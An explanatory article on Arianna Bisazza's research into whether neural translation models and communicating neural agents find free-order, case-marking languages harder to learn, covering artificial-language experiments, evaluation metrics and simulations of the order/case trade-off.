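# Arianna Bisazza's research on free-order case-marking languages and how well neural networks learn them

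## Word order, case marking and what makes a language hard for a neural network

English speakers show who did what to whom mostly through word order. Speakers of Russian, Latin or Tamil put much of this information into noun endings, so they can vary the order more freely. In *On the Difficulty of Translating Free-Order Case-Marking Languages*, Bisazza, Üstün and Sportel (2021) asked whether neural networks are worse at translating from languages like Russian than from languages like English.

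Arianna Bisazza is an associate professor at the University of Groningen and leads the research group InCLow (Interpretable, Cognitively inspired, Low-resource Language Models). She studies why some languages are harder for computers to learn than others. According to the University of Groningen's *Training language computers like children learn a language* (2024), the Dutch Research Council awarded her an €800,000 Vidi grant in 2023 for this research, which draws on how children learn language.

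The question matters in practice because training text is scarce for most of the world's languages. If the grammar of some languages also makes a network need more text, networks trained on equal amounts of text will do worse on those languages.

### Order and endings

The Czech sentence *Robot maluje kočku* means "the robot paints the cat". The ending *-u* on *kočku* (dictionary form *kočka*) marks the cat as the object. Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* that the subject (S), object (O) and verb (V) can therefore stand in any of their six possible orders with the same core meaning. In English, swapping the two nouns makes the cat the painter, and moving the verb to the front means the sentence is no longer a statement.

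The Czech ending is an example of case marking, the use of an ending or particle on a noun to show its role, such as subject or object. A language has fixed order if its grammar sets the positions of S, O and V, and free order if they can vary without changing who does what. Free order is not random, because speakers use position for other purposes, such as putting first what the listener already knows.

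Freedom also comes in degrees. Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson (2015), in *Quantifying Word Order Freedom in Dependency Corpora*, measured it in grammatically annotated texts from 34 languages, using conditional entropy:

$$H(X|C) = -\sum_{c} p(c) \sum_{x} p(x|c)\,\log p(x|c)$$

Here *c* is a set of grammatical relations, say a verb with a noun as subject and another as object, and *x* is the order in which the words appear. The value is zero when the relations completely determine the order, and it rises as the possible orders become more evenly mixed. For subjects and objects, Tamil, Latin and Hungarian came out freest, with English, French and Irish near the other end. Every language above 0.625 on this scale had case marking. The reverse did not hold: Persian, Hindi and Turkish mark case, yet the order of subject and object varied little in the texts. (Bisazza and colleagues list Turkish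 among the highly flexible languages. Probably Turkish grammar permits orders that writers seldom use.)

Free word order seems to require case marking, but case marking can exist without free order. More loosely, languages with free order tend to have rich case marking, while those with fixed order tend to have little or none. This is called the order/case trade-off. The usual explanation is that a case ending is wasted effort if position already identifies the subject, but listeners will misunderstand if neither does. People who learn invented languages in experiments tend towards the same trade-off.

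The largest body of evidence for the order/case trade-off concerns word structure in general. In *The statistical trade-off between word order and word structure*, Koplenig, Meyer and colleagues (2016) made two altered versions of each of 1,559 Bible translations in 1,196 languages. In one they shuffled the words within every verse. In the other they replaced each distinct word with a random string of the same length, which kept the order but hid any endings that words shared. They then estimated how much harder each version was to compress, using the increase from shuffling to measure the information in word order and the increase from masking to measure the information in word structure. Languages with more information in one tended to have less in the other, with a rank correlation of −0.71 or stronger in each of the six biblical books examined. Translations of the Gospel of Mark show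 the same relation over time, with Old English relying more on word structure and Modern English more on order. Because masking hides past-tense endings as well as case endings, the result supports a general trade-off between order and morphology (the internal structure of words), of which the order/case trade-off is one part.

Case marking is often syncretic, meaning that different roles share an ending, as subject and object do in Russian neuter nouns. Of the 198 languages that Baerman and Brown classify in *Feature 28A* of the World Atlas of Language Structures, 123 have no case marking, 40 have syncretic case and 35 have case without syncretism. Slightly more than half of the languages that mark case therefore leave some roles ambiguous, and an experiment that uses only unambiguous endings tests the easier half.

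### Learnability and inductive bias

In this literature, learnability is how well a given model learns a language, and from how much data. For models that predict text, the common measure is surprisal, the average of −log *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or word piece that came next. Lower surprisal means better learning. Learnability depends on both the model and the language, so a language that is hard for a network may be easy for a child.

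An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to prefer some patterns over others before or beyond what the data show. For example, a network might tend to treat the first noun as the subject. In a free-order language, many thousands of object-first sentences will correct this tendency, but a few hundred may not. An experiment that uses only one large training set can therefore miss a bias that the same network would show with less data.

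Free-order case-marking languages could be hard for a neural network for two reasons. Word positions vary, and because each noun can take several endings, there are more distinct word forms, each of which occurs less often. Only the first reason concerns word order, so a good experiment has to test them separately.

### Translation networks and their scores

Neural machine translation (NMT) is translation by a neural network trained on sentences paired with their translations. An encoder turns the source sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder uses these to produce the translation one word or word piece at a time.

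Recurrent networks and Transformers represent word position differently. A recurrent network reads words in sequence and updates an internal state after each, so position is built into the order of computation. The BiLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) makes two such passes, one from each end of the sentence. A Transformer processes all the words in parallel and gets their order from a vector for each position, which it combines with the vector for the word there. One might expect variable word order to hurt recurrent networks more, and the 2021 translation study tested both designs.

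The usual automatic score of translation quality is BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference:

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Each *pₙ* is the share of *n*-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, and *BP* is a penalty for output that is too short. If the reference reads "the robot paints the cat" and the system produces "the cat paints the robot", all five words and three of the four word pairs match, although the meaning is reversed. The longer sequences don't match, but in a long sentence such a swap changes only a few of them. RIBES, a second score, compares the ranks of the words in the output with their ranks in the reference, so it is more directly sensitive to words that are far from their correct positions.

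Another weakness of BLEU is that its scores are comparable only when the target language stays the same, which affects the design of every experiment on this question. BLEU counts matching word sequences, and the number of sequences to match differs between target languages. *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "I will have been programming", which is five words in English but could be one in a language with enough endings.

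### Why comparing real languages settles little

Comparing a network trained on Russian with one trained on English doesn't isolate the effect of word order, because the available texts differ in size and subject, and the languages also differ in vocabulary, sentence length and many other points of grammar. As a result, early findings conflicted. In *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019) cite one comparison in which networks predicted verb agreement worse in English than in Russian, Italian or Hebrew, and another in which they did substantially worse in Basque than in published results for English, with a separate training corpus for each language.

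Bugliarello and colleagues removed the problem of unequal texts. From Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, they took the same 190,733 sentences in English and 20 other languages, and trained 40 Transformers to translate each language into and out of English. They also replaced BLEU with a measure meant to be comparable across target languages, cross-mutual information:

$$\mathrm{XMI}(S \to T) = H_{LM}(T) - H_{MT}(T|S)$$

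XMI measures how much the source sentence helps a model predict its translation. It is the uncertainty about a target sentence for a model that sees only the target language, minus the uncertainty left for a translation model that has also seen the source. XMI and BLEU can disagree about which translation direction is easier. English to Finnish has a much lower BLEU score than Finnish to English (30.5 against 38.2), but it is the easier direction by XMI, at 98.0 bits per sentence against 92.1.

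They then looked for properties of the languages that predicted XMI. After correction for the number of tests, only the type-token ratio, the number of distinct word forms divided by the number of running words, was a significant predictor. Translation was harder when the source language had a higher ratio. Morphological complexity, the average distance between grammatically linked words, and six kinds of distance between source and target language were not significant.

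This is only weak evidence that grammar does not matter. The complexity of the source language correlated with difficulty (−0.43, p = 0.0056), and the correlation missed only the strict corrected threshold of 0.0029. It shrank to −0.26, however, among translations into English alone. The type-token ratio also partly measures morphology, since a language with many endings has many word forms. Bisazza and colleagues add that the Europarl languages are few and not very diverse. The twenty languages differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of one feature, even when the texts are carefully matched.

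### Artificial languages

To isolate the effect of one feature, researchers make languages that differ only in that feature. Some write miniature languages with a tiny vocabulary and a few grammar rules. These give complete control but don't look much like real text. Others alter English by rule, changing the word order or word endings while keeping the content.

Gary Lupyan and Morten Christiansen took the first route in 2002, training small recurrent networks to identify who does what to whom in languages modelled on English, Italian, Turkish and Serbo-Croatian. Christiansen and Dale report in *The Role of Learning and Development in Language Evolution* that, on reversible sentences, in which either noun could plausibly be the subject, the networks did best on Turkish at first. Performance on English and Italian quickly caught up, but Serbo-Croatian trailed until the networks had much more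 training on it. Children had shown a similar sequence in a 1982 study by Dan Slobin and Thomas Bever. Turkish has flexible order but very regular endings, English has regular order, and Serbo-Croatian is irregular in both. Learning seems to have depended on how reliable the signal was, whether it came from order or from endings.

Ravfogel and colleagues created altered versions of English from the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper sentences. They used it because experts had drawn its grammatical trees, so errors by an automatic parser could not distort the results. For every verb, they moved the subject and object to their new positions, along with everything that belonged to them, such as relative clauses. Negations, auxiliaries and adverbs kept their positions relative to the verb. In SOV order, "the man eats the apples" became "the man the apples eats". They made one corpus for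 each of the six orders and a flexible one in which they chose an order at random for every sentence.

They then removed the English plural markers and attached a suffix to the main noun of each subject and object: *-kar* for a singular subject, *-kon* for a plural subject, *-kin* for a singular object and *-ker* for a plural one. Each verb took the suffix of its subject followed by that of its object, so "eat" with a singular subject and a plural object became *eatkarker*. A partly syncretic version used one ending for both singular subjects and plural objects, as in Basque. A fully syncretic version marked only singular or plural.

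In the agreement prediction task, the researchers deleted a verb from a sentence, and a BiLSTM had to predict whether the verb's subject was singular or plural and whether its object was singular, plural or absent. Object recall in the table is the share of sentences with an object for which the network predicted one.

| Version of English | Subject accuracy (%) | Object accuracy (%) | Object recall (%) |
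|---|---|---|---|
| Original order, no case | 95.7 | 90.0 | 85.4 |
| SOV, no case | 90.6 | 79.2 | 63.3 |
| VOS, no case | 89.5 | 84.0 | 77.8 |
| Flexible, no case | 88.6 | 74.1 | 60.2 |
| Flexible, number-only endings | 96.0 | 86.1 | 79.7 |
| Flexible, partly syncretic case | 99.3 | 93.6 | 88.9 |
| Flexible, unambiguous case | 99.2 | 98.7 | 98.0 |

In a language with flexible word order and no case marking, a sentence such as "the lawyer saw the doctor" is ambiguous to both humans and machines. The low scores for such languages therefore do not reveal a bias.

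SOV and VOS are different, because their order does identify the subject. In both, the object stands between the subject and the verb, and the network tended to take the nearer noun for the subject. To find out whether this preference came from the network or from the data, Ravfogel and colleagues trained it only on sentences without an object. In SOV, such sentences fit both the rule that the subject comes first and the rule that it is the noun closest before the verb. On new sentences whose object differed from the subject in number, subject accuracy fell to about 60% for SOV and 48% for VOS. It stayed above 92% when subject and object were both singular or both plural, since choosing the wrong noun then still gave the right answer. Because the training data fit both rules equally well, the preference for the nearer noun is direct evidence of an inductive bias in the network.

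The high scores for case marking may overstate how much case helped, because the endings on the nouns showed number as well as role, and number was what the network had to predict. A network that spotted *-kon* had found a plural subject and mostly needed to check that it belonged to the right verb. Even endings that showed only number raised subject accuracy under flexible order from 88.6% to 96.0%. Bisazza and colleagues cite this work as showing that agreement is harder to predict in free-order languages, but that is true only of the version without case. With unambiguous endings, the network scored higher on flexible order than on ordinary English. In translation, the endings reveal less of the answer. A network translating into a fixed-order language must put the right noun in the subject's place, and an ending that shows number does not identify that noun unless it also shows role.

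## Translation experiments with miniature languages and altered English

Bisazza and colleagues ran two sets of experiments, first with a miniature language and then with altered English. In both, they changed only the source language and kept the target the same, so the BLEU scores were comparable.

### The miniature language

Every sentence in the miniature language has a verb, a subject and an object, and each noun may take an adjective. With six nouns, six verbs and six adjectives, the grammar allows at most 10,584 sentences. The researchers generated 10,000, each with a translation into a Dutch-like language with fixed SVO order, and used 80% of them for training. The networks therefore saw most of the language, so scarce data is very unlikely to explain any difference.

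The source language had three versions. In the VSO version, "follows the little cat the friendly dog" means that the cat follows the dog. In the VOS version, the same words mean that the dog follows the cat. The third version mixes the two orders at random and marks the subject with *#S* and the object with *#O*, as in "follows the little cat#S the friendly dog#O". The verb comes first in both orders, so only these endings identify the subject.

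The researchers trained a BiLSTM, a two-layer Transformer and a six-layer Transformer, and counted the sentences each translated without error. Within 1,000 training steps, every network reached perfect accuracy on every version, except the six-layer Transformer on the mixed version. The researchers think that network was probably too large for such a simple task.

All the networks took slightly longer to learn the mixed version. The delay shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers split the endings from the nouns, so the extra word forms can't fully explain it. The delay may also arise because each meaning has two possible orders in the mixed version, which doubles the number of possible sentences, while the training set stayed the same size. The researchers took the delay as a hint that real free-order languages need more training data, and tested this with altered English.

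### One sentence in several versions

The second set of experiments used 1.9 million English-French sentence pairs from Europarl for training. French has fixed SVO order and fairly simple word endings. An automatic parser found the subjects, objects and verbs in the English sentences, and a modified version of the program by Ravfogel and colleagues rearranged them.

Four versions have a fixed order (SVO, SOV, VSO or VOS). In the random-order version, the program picks one of the six possible orders for each sentence. The researchers combined random order with no case, syncretic case or unambiguous case. In another version, they shuffled all the words to test how well a network can translate without information from word order. They also removed number agreement from the verbs, so "says" became "say".

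The table shows one short clause from the paper's example, with and without endings. Every version uses SOV order to make the endings easier to compare. In the endings, *nsubj* stands for subject, *dobj* for direct object, *arg* for either, and *sg* and *pl* for singular and plural.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | Her sisters often invited her. |
| SOV, no case | Her sisters her often invited. |
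| SOV, syncretic case | Her sisters.arg.pl she.arg.sg often invited.arg.pl. |
| SOV, unambiguous case | Her sisters.nsubj.pl she.dobj.sg often invited.dobj.sg.nsubj.pl. |

The version without case still contains the English object pronoun "her", so it isn't entirely caseless. A network can use the difference between "she" and "her", or "we" and "us", to tell subject from object in any word order.

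### The challenge set

A network can often translate a sentence correctly without working out its grammar. If a sentence contains "committee", "report" and "adopted", the committee must have adopted the report. A good score on ordinary text therefore doesn't prove that a network can identify subjects and objects from word order or case endings.

To test this ability directly, Bisazza and colleagues built a challenge set of 7,200 short sentences in which either noun could plausibly be the subject, such as "The president thanks the minister" and its reverse, "The minister thanks the president". The sentences combine ten nouns, singular and plural, with ten verbs, affirmative and negative. This gives exactly 7,200 sentences if no noun appears twice in the same sentence, and in half of them one noun is singular and the other plural.

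The researchers report RIBES scores for this set. In its standard form, RIBES is

$$\mathrm{RIBES} = \frac{\tau + 1}{2} \times P^{0.25} \times BP^{0.10}$$

where *τ* is a rank correlation, *P* is the share of output words that match the reference, and *BP* is the same length penalty as in BLEU. The first factor is simply the share of word pairs that stand in the right relative order. Isozaki, Hirao and colleagues (2010), in *Automatic Evaluation of Translation Quality for Distant Language Pairs*, give the example of a system that produces "Bob hit John yesterday" when the reference is "John hit Bob yesterday". Three of the six word pairs keep their order, so this factor is 0.5, although the translation reverses who hit whom.

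A RIBES score of 74 (out of 100) therefore doesn't mean that 74% of the sentences were translated correctly. In the French for "The president thanks the minister", swapping the nouns also leaves half the word pairs in order, if the scorer distinguishes *Le* from *le* and ignores the full stop. A network that translated every word correctly but guessed which noun was the subject would then average about 75.

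### Results with 1.9 million sentence pairs

| Source language | Transformer, BLEU | Transformer, challenge RIBES | BiLSTM, BLEU | BiLSTM, challenge RIBES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 38.3 | 97.7 | 39.4 | 98.0 |
| Fixed order (average of four) | 37.8 | 97.6 | 37.9 | 97.9 |
| Random order, no case | 37.5 | 74.1 | 37.1 | 75.1 |
| Random order, syncretic case | 37.3 | 84.4 | 36.9 | 75.4 |
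| Random order, unambiguous case | 37.3 | 98.1 | 37.3 | 97.7 |
| All words shuffled | 25.8 | 83.2 | 18.5 | 79.4 |

On ordinary text, random order lowered the Transformer's score by at most half a BLEU point, even without case endings. That small drop is misleading. On the challenge set, random order without endings lowered the score from 97.6 to 74.1, which was unavoidable because nothing in these sentences identifies the subject. Unambiguous endings raised it to 98.1, so with this much data the Transformer learned to use endings as well as it used position.

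Syncretic case raised the Transformer's score only partway, to 84.4. The noun endings show number but not role, so the gain probably came from verb agreement. In the example above, *invited* has a plural ending that matches *sisters* and not *she*. Such agreement identifies the subject whenever the two nouns differ in number, as they do in half the challenge sentences. If the Transformer solved that half and guessed the rest, its score should be about midway between 74.1 and 98.1, at 86.1, which is close to the actual score. The BiLSTM gained almost nothing from syncretic case (75.1 to 75.4), so it seems not to have learned to use the agreement.

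The Transformer scored 83.2 on shuffled sentences but only 74.1 on random order without case, which is hard to explain because shuffling all the words should make the subject at least as hard to find. The BiLSTM shows a smaller difference in the same direction. The paper doesn't comment on this. Depending on how the scorer treats capitals and full stops, pure guessing could score anywhere from about 60 to 84, but that applies equally to both versions. Either the shuffled sentences still contained some clue to the subject, or the networks trained on random order made extra mistakes unrelated to who did what. Either way, a gap of several points on this test may not be entirely due to differences in identifying subjects and objects.

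### Recurrent networks and scrambled German

The BiLSTM was a little more sensitive to order than the Transformer. It did best on SVO, the order closest to French, and lost far more when all the words were out of order. But when case was unambiguous, random order lowered its score by only 0.6 BLEU points, compared with 0.5 for the Transformer.

Earlier work had suggested a larger difference. In *Automatically Extracting Challenge Sets for Non-local Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen and Abend (2019) applied the same arbitrary permutation to about 131,000 German sentences of exactly 18 words. Translation into English dropped by 2.65 BLEU points for a BiLSTM and by 1.18 for a Transformer with the usual sinusoidal position vectors, which come from a fixed formula. A Transformer that learned its position vectors during training did no worse than before. Bisazza and colleagues conclude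 that this experiment may have overestimated how much recurrent networks depend on source and target words being in the same order, because real languages move whole phrases rather than scattering their words.

That is plausible, but the BiLSTM in the 2021 study also had almost fifteen times as many sentences to learn from, and the researchers didn't train it on smaller samples. The small loss could be due to the intact phrases, the extra data or both.

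The German experiments also give a reason to be cautious about near-perfect scores on the challenge set's short sentences, where subject, verb and object are never far apart. Choshen and Abend checked translations of German expressions whose parts are separated, such as a verb and its particle. The expression was translated correctly in 60% of cases with one word between the parts, 54% with two and 38% with five.

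### Results with less data

To imitate languages with little translated text, Bisazza and colleagues trained the Transformer again on 100,000 and on 10,000 sentence pairs. They also added a version with fixed SOV order and the same case endings as the free-order language, which makes it possible to estimate the effects of the endings and of free order separately. The difference between SOV without case and SOV with case estimates the effect of the endings, and the further drop to random order with case estimates the effect of free order. The table gives both differences for the challenge RIBES scores.

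| Sentence pairs | SOV | SOV with case | Random order with case | Cost of endings | Further cost of free order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 69.5 | 64.9 | 57.4 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| 100,000 | 89.8 | 86.5 | 84.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.9 million | 97.2 | 97.7 | 98.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

With 10,000 sentence pairs, the free-order case-marking language scored 12.1 points below SOV, and free order accounted for more of the gap than the case endings did. The gap fell to 5.3 points with 100,000 pairs and disappeared with 1.9 million. The differences were in the same direction but smaller on ordinary text, where RIBES scores with 10,000 pairs were 64.1 for SOV, 63.1 for SOV with case and 61.6 for random order with case.

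There is therefore fairly good evidence that free-order case-marking languages need more data, at least for these artificial ones. It is less certain exactly how much of the effect comes from the endings and how much from the order, because for the smaller samples the study gives only averages over a few training runs. It doesn't report how much the runs varied, so a difference of 2.0 points could be partly due to chance.

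When data are scarce, the challenge set also tests vocabulary. Its rarest word occurs about 80 times in Europarl, so it would occur less than once on average in a sample of 10,000 pairs, which is about 1/190 of the full training set. A word with 2,000 occurrences would appear only about ten times, and case marking divides those ten among several forms. This may be why adding case endings to random order lowered the score from 63.1 to 57.4 with 10,000 pairs, although only the endings reveal the subject. With 100,000 pairs, the endings raised the score from 72.9 to 84.5.

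### Types of ending and other target languages

Endings such as *.nsubj.sg* are unusually transparent because one part shows the role and another the number. Turkish endings also separate case and number, but a single Russian ending expresses both. The researchers imitated the Russian type with Ravfogel and colleagues' indivisible endings, such as *-kar* for a singular subject. In a third system, they also divided the words at random into three declensions, groups that take different endings, as in Latin. A plural subject might then end in *-kon*, *-pon* or *-po*, depending on its declension.

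With 10,000 sentence pairs and random word order, RIBES on the challenge set fell from 57.4 with the transparent endings to 54.8 with the fused ones and 53.1 with declensions. With 100,000 pairs, the scores were 84.5, 85.4 and 84.4, so the ranking had disappeared. On ordinary text, the declensions did slightly better than the simpler fused endings with 10,000 pairs (7.7 BLEU against 7.1). Bisazza and her colleagues suspect that their case systems, which mark only three roles and number, are too limited to affect overall quality much. Finnish and Russian nouns have many more forms.

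They also replaced French with Czech and Dutch as the target language, using 100,000 sentence pairs. Unlike Czech, Dutch has no case on nouns and only moderately flexible order. Measured by RIBES, fixed SOV was again the easiest source language and the version with case marking the hardest, so the result doesn't depend on translating into French. The BLEU differences were even smaller than for French.

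### How far this applies to real languages

Real speakers have reasons for the order they choose. They put known information first and, as Futrell and colleagues mention, may also begin with the words that come to mind most easily. They also use some orders much more than others. A language in which all six orders are equally likely is therefore an extreme case, and it probably exaggerates how much difficulty free order causes. In one respect, though, random order may be easier to translate than the free order of a language like Russian, which can express emphasis that the translator has to convey.

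The case systems are probably too easy to learn. Syncretic case is common, but the researchers left it out of the experiments with less data. It was harder to learn than the other kind even with 1.9 million sentence pairs, so a realistic language with little text could be at a greater disadvantage than the table suggests.

The endings also enlarged the vocabulary, by 180% for the two simpler systems and 250% for declensions. Bugliarello and colleagues found that translation was harder from languages with more distinct word forms, so the loss from endings shown in the table may come mainly from having more forms to learn. The further loss from free order is a fairer measure of the effect of order itself, since both languages in that comparison have the same endings, though it might be smaller in a language with fewer word forms. Mayer Martins and colleagues later found that the structure of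 a language's vocabulary strongly predicts how much irregular order hurts a language model.

All the versions also come from English. The parser made mistakes, and the authors say this is why even the SVO version scored lower than the original (37.7 BLEU against 38.3 for the Transformer). They argue that the mistakes affect every version and so don't undermine the comparisons. That is reasonable for comparing fixed with random order, but in a case-marking version a wrong parse can produce a wrong ending as well as a wrong position.

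White and Cotterell (2021), in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*, object that altered English keeps the English order inside phrases. They were criticising the work of Ravfogel and colleagues, but the 2021 translation study has the same problem. Its SOV version still has prepositions, for example, whereas SOV languages such as Japanese usually put such words after the noun. This could favour the main word orders that usually occur with English-style phrases. White and Cotterell built 64 artificial languages from invented words, covering every combination of six choices about order, and trained language models on 8,000 sentences at a time. The performance of recurrent networks varied little across the languages, but Transformers learned some orders clearly more easily than others.

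With 1.9 million pairs, the Transformer's scores on the four fixed orders in altered English were within 0.3 BLEU points of each other. But Bisazza and colleagues tried only one fixed order, SOV, with less data, and another might have given a different gap. With 10,000 pairs, original English scored 74.2 on the challenge set, 4.7 points above SOV. Some of that difference may come from parsing errors and the missing verb agreement, but the full difference is as large as the estimated drop in score from the endings.

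Because only the source language varied, the study measures how well a network handles free word order and case marking in its input, not in its output. A network translating into Russian has to choose a word order and produce every ending correctly. Bisazza and colleagues suggest testing altered target languages with a measure such as XMI instead of BLEU.

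## Simulations of neural agents that learn a language and then use it

Ease of learning alone doesn't seem to explain the trade-off between word order and case marking, since the Transformer in the 2021 translation study eventually learned a language with fixed order and redundant case endings just as well.

One possible explanation is that speakers reshape a language as they use it. A translation network can't do this to its source language. With Yuchen Lian and Tessa Verhoef of Leiden University, Bisazza has studied this possibility in simulations where small networks, called neural agents, both produce and interpret sentences.

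### The human experiment

The simulations follow an experiment in which Fedzechkina, Newport and Jaeger (*Balancing Effort and Information Transmission During Language Acquisition*, 2016) taught English speakers one of two miniature languages. They recruited participants until 20 people had learned each language. Both languages had six nouns, four verbs and a marker, *kah*, which followed 67% of objects and no subjects. The fixed-order language used only SOV, while the free-order language used SOV and OSV equally often.

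In three sessions on different days, participants watched short videos, such as a chef hugging a referee, and heard descriptions of them. At the end of each session, they described new videos themselves, with no listener who might misunderstand them.

By the third day, the fixed-order group marked only 41% of objects. The free-order group marked 71%, which was not significantly more than the 67% marked in the language they had heard. The groups therefore diverged mainly because the fixed-order group dropped the marker, which word order made redundant. Most people in the free-order group kept using both orders, though three came to favour SOV and five OSV. The group as a whole marked 85% of objects in OSV sentences but only 55% in SOV sentences, perhaps because OSV is so unusual in English.

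To compare such different strategies, Fedzechkina and colleagues measured effort and uncertainty. Effort is the average length of a sentence, which they counted in syllables and the later simulations count in words. Uncertainty is how much doubt remains about who did what, for a listener who knows the grammar perfectly:

$$H(\text{roles}|\text{form}) = -\sum p(\text{form},\text{roles})\,\log_2 p(\text{roles}|\text{form})$$

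The starting free-order language has three sentence forms, each used a third of the time: noun–noun–verb, noun–*kah*–noun–verb and noun–noun–*kah*–verb. The two forms with *kah* leave no doubt. The form without it has two equally likely readings, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the average is 1/3 × 1 = 0.33 bits. Two-thirds of the sentences have four words and the rest have three, for an average of 3.67. The fixed-order language takes the same effort but has no uncertainty. (The appendix to the 2023 simulation study swaps the labels for forms and roles, but its value is also 0.33.)

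Of the 20 people who learned the free-order language, 12 removed all uncertainty from it. Of the 20 who learned the fixed-order language, 14 reduced their effort.

### Simulations without a need to be understood

Early simulations didn't reproduce this behaviour. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Word-order biases in deep-agent emergent communication*, trained recurrent networks to describe routes across a grid in sentences such as "left 2 right 1 up 3". In some of the languages, a marker such as "first" or "second" before each phrase showed its place in the route, much as a case marker shows a noun's role. Each trained network then taught a new one, for ten generations.

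In languages with both fixed order and markers, the number of markers never fell. Free order did become more regular. Routes with five segments allowed 120 phrase orders, but no network in the last generation used more than ten. The researchers suggested that redundant markers survived because long sentences required no effort from a network.

Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef (2021), in *The Effect of Efficient Messaging and Input Variability*, tested this idea along with two others from research on language evolution. To imitate a preference for less effort, they had each teaching network generate several sentences and pass on the shortest. The networks began to drop whole phrases instead of just markers, so the sentences left out part of the route.

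They also made the starting language less consistent. When it mixed three sentence types (fixed order with markers, fixed order without, and free order with markers), the proportions stayed fairly stable for 20 generations. When each marker had a 10% chance of being absent, the language soon became unintelligible. Finally, they trained each new network on only half the data, because human learners also have to generalise from limited examples. The proportions again hardly changed.

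Combining the mixed language with the preference for short sentences worked for about five generations, as fixed order without markers replaced the other types. But the sentences kept shrinking, and by generation 10 the description "right 1 up 2 down 1 right 3" had sometimes become just "right 1". The training did not penalise sentences that a listener would misunderstand. Lian (2025) explains in the doctoral thesis *Emergence of linguistic universals in neural agents* that these failures suggested adding a measure of communicative success.

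### How NeLLCom works

*Communication Drives the Emergence of Language Universals in Neural Agents* (Lian, Bisazza and Verhoef, 2023) uses NeLLCom (Neural-agent Language Learning and Communication), a system that pairs a speaker network with a listener network. The speaker receives a meaning with three parts: an action, who does it and whom it is done to, such as CHASE, TOM and JERRY. It converts each part into a vector, combines the vectors and produces a sentence word by word with a small recurrent network. The listener reads the sentence with another recurrent network and predicts the three parts.

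The parts of a meaning have no order, unlike in the grid simulations, where each meaning was a sequence and a network might have favoured a word order just because it matched the order of the input.

In the first of two training stages, supervised learning, the speaker learns to produce example sentences for given meanings, and the listener learns to recover the meanings from the sentences. The program generates a new sentence for each meaning on every pass through the data so that a network can't memorise which meanings go with a marker.

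In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the speaker produces its own sentences and the pair receives a reward:

$$r = \log p_L(A|\hat u) + \log p_L(a|\hat u) + \log p_L(p|\hat u)$$

Here *û* is the speaker's sentence, *A* is the action, *a* is the doer and *p* is the one affected. Each term is the log of the probability the listener gives to the correct answer. The reward is near zero if the listener is confident and right, and strongly negative if it is wrong. Training makes well-understood sentences more likely relative to others. It doesn't reward short sentences, and the speaker may use up to ten words.

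The two languages have the same grammars as in the human experiment, but with ten participants and eight actions to describe. Because nobody acts on themselves, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 possible meanings. The researchers used 480 for training and 240 for testing, and trained 20 pairs of networks on each language.

### What changed after communication

After supervised learning alone, the speakers used word orders and markers in nearly the same proportions as their training data, though they slightly overused markers in the fixed-order language. People had changed their language without a listener, but the networks did so only in the second stage.

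| | People, third day | Network pairs, after communication |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order: shorter sentences than in the input | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Free order: objects marked (67% in the input) | 71% | about 55% |
| Free order: balance of SOV and OSV (equal in the input) | about equal | OSV about twice as common |
| Free order: clear preference for one order | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

In the fixed-order language, the networks behaved much like people. In the free-order language, people mostly kept both orders and relied on markers, while the networks tended to settle on one order and use fewer markers, though either strategy can make a language clearer.

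Understanding of new meanings in the free-order language rose from 38.7% after supervised learning to 61.5% during communication. Lian and colleagues attribute the low starting score to the language's ambiguity, but ambiguity can't fully explain it, because a listener that used every marker and guessed the roles in unmarked sentences would score about 83%. The networks reached 85.2% on meanings from the training set, so they probably also had trouble applying the language to new ones. Some of the later gain may therefore reflect better generalisation rather than a clearer language, especially since the language's average uncertainty stayed close to its starting value.

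The researchers also point out that pairs with longer sentences had less uncertainty, as a trade-off would predict. Much of this relationship is arithmetic, because if both orders remain equally common and a random share *m* of objects has a marker, the average sentence has 3 + *m* words and 1 − *m* bits of uncertainty, which add up to 4. One pair settled on OSV but still marked almost every object, ending with 3.91 words and 0.08 bits. Another dropped most markers without settling on an order, ending with 3.19 words and 0.77 bits. Both totals are close to 4, even though these are the two combinations that human languages tend to avoid.

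Only one pair clearly did better. It used SOV 76% of the time and kept most of its markers for OSV, which gave it 3.39 words and just 0.09 bits. Several people found similarly efficient solutions.

These results also depend on the stage of training. OSV was twice as common as SOV around round 50, when communication was most successful, but this ratio doesn't describe a stable language. In the last of the 60 rounds, most pairs of agents stopped communicating successfully, which Lian and colleagues attribute to a known instability of the learning algorithm.

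### From pairs to groups

People both speak and listen, usually with more than one partner. Lian, Verhoef and Bisazza (2024), in *NeLLCom-X*, therefore gave every agent a speaking network and a listening network that share vectors for words and meanings. Each agent also regularly practises on its own sentences. Without this practice, two agents could understand each other but stop understanding their own sentences.

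The researchers first repeated the earlier experiment with 50 such agents per language. Marking fell from 67% to 50% in the fixed-order language but stayed near 67% on average in the free-order language. This contrast is better evidence for the order/case trade-off than the relationship between effort and uncertainty, because only the starting word order differed. But many agents in the free-order language settled on one order and kept their now redundant markers. When the researchers lowered the starting rate of marking to 50%, agents that settled on an order dropped their markers, so the frequencies in the starting language affect which solution emerges.

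In the group experiments, all agents started with a language that had equal proportions of SOV and OSV order and 50% case marking. They communicated in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 20, with about 200 turns per agent regardless of group size. Larger groups developed more consistent word order and fewer redundant languages. The correlation between word-order variation and marker use rose from 0.32 across pairs to 0.73 across groups of 20. Doubling the number of rounds for pairs raised their correlation only to 0.33, so more practice doesn't explain the difference.

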